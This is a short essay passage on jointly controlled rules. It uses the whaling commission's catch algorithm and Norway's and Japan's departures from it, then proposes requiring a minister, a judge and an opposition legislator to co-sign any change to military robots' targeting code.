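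The parties also have to agree on any changes to the rule. Norway used the whaling commission's algorithm but chose its own tuning, so the formula did not constrain Norway as the commission had intended. Even joint control has limits, because a strong country can usually bear the consequences of leaving, as Japan did when it left the whaling commission in 2019.

Armies cannot publish their targeting code, but they could require joint approval for changes to it. For example, a defence minister might need a judge and an opposition legislator to co-sign any update that removes the rule against robots firing at citizens. The robots would have to reject updates without all three signatures, and the engineers who built that safeguard would need to answer to someone other than the minister.
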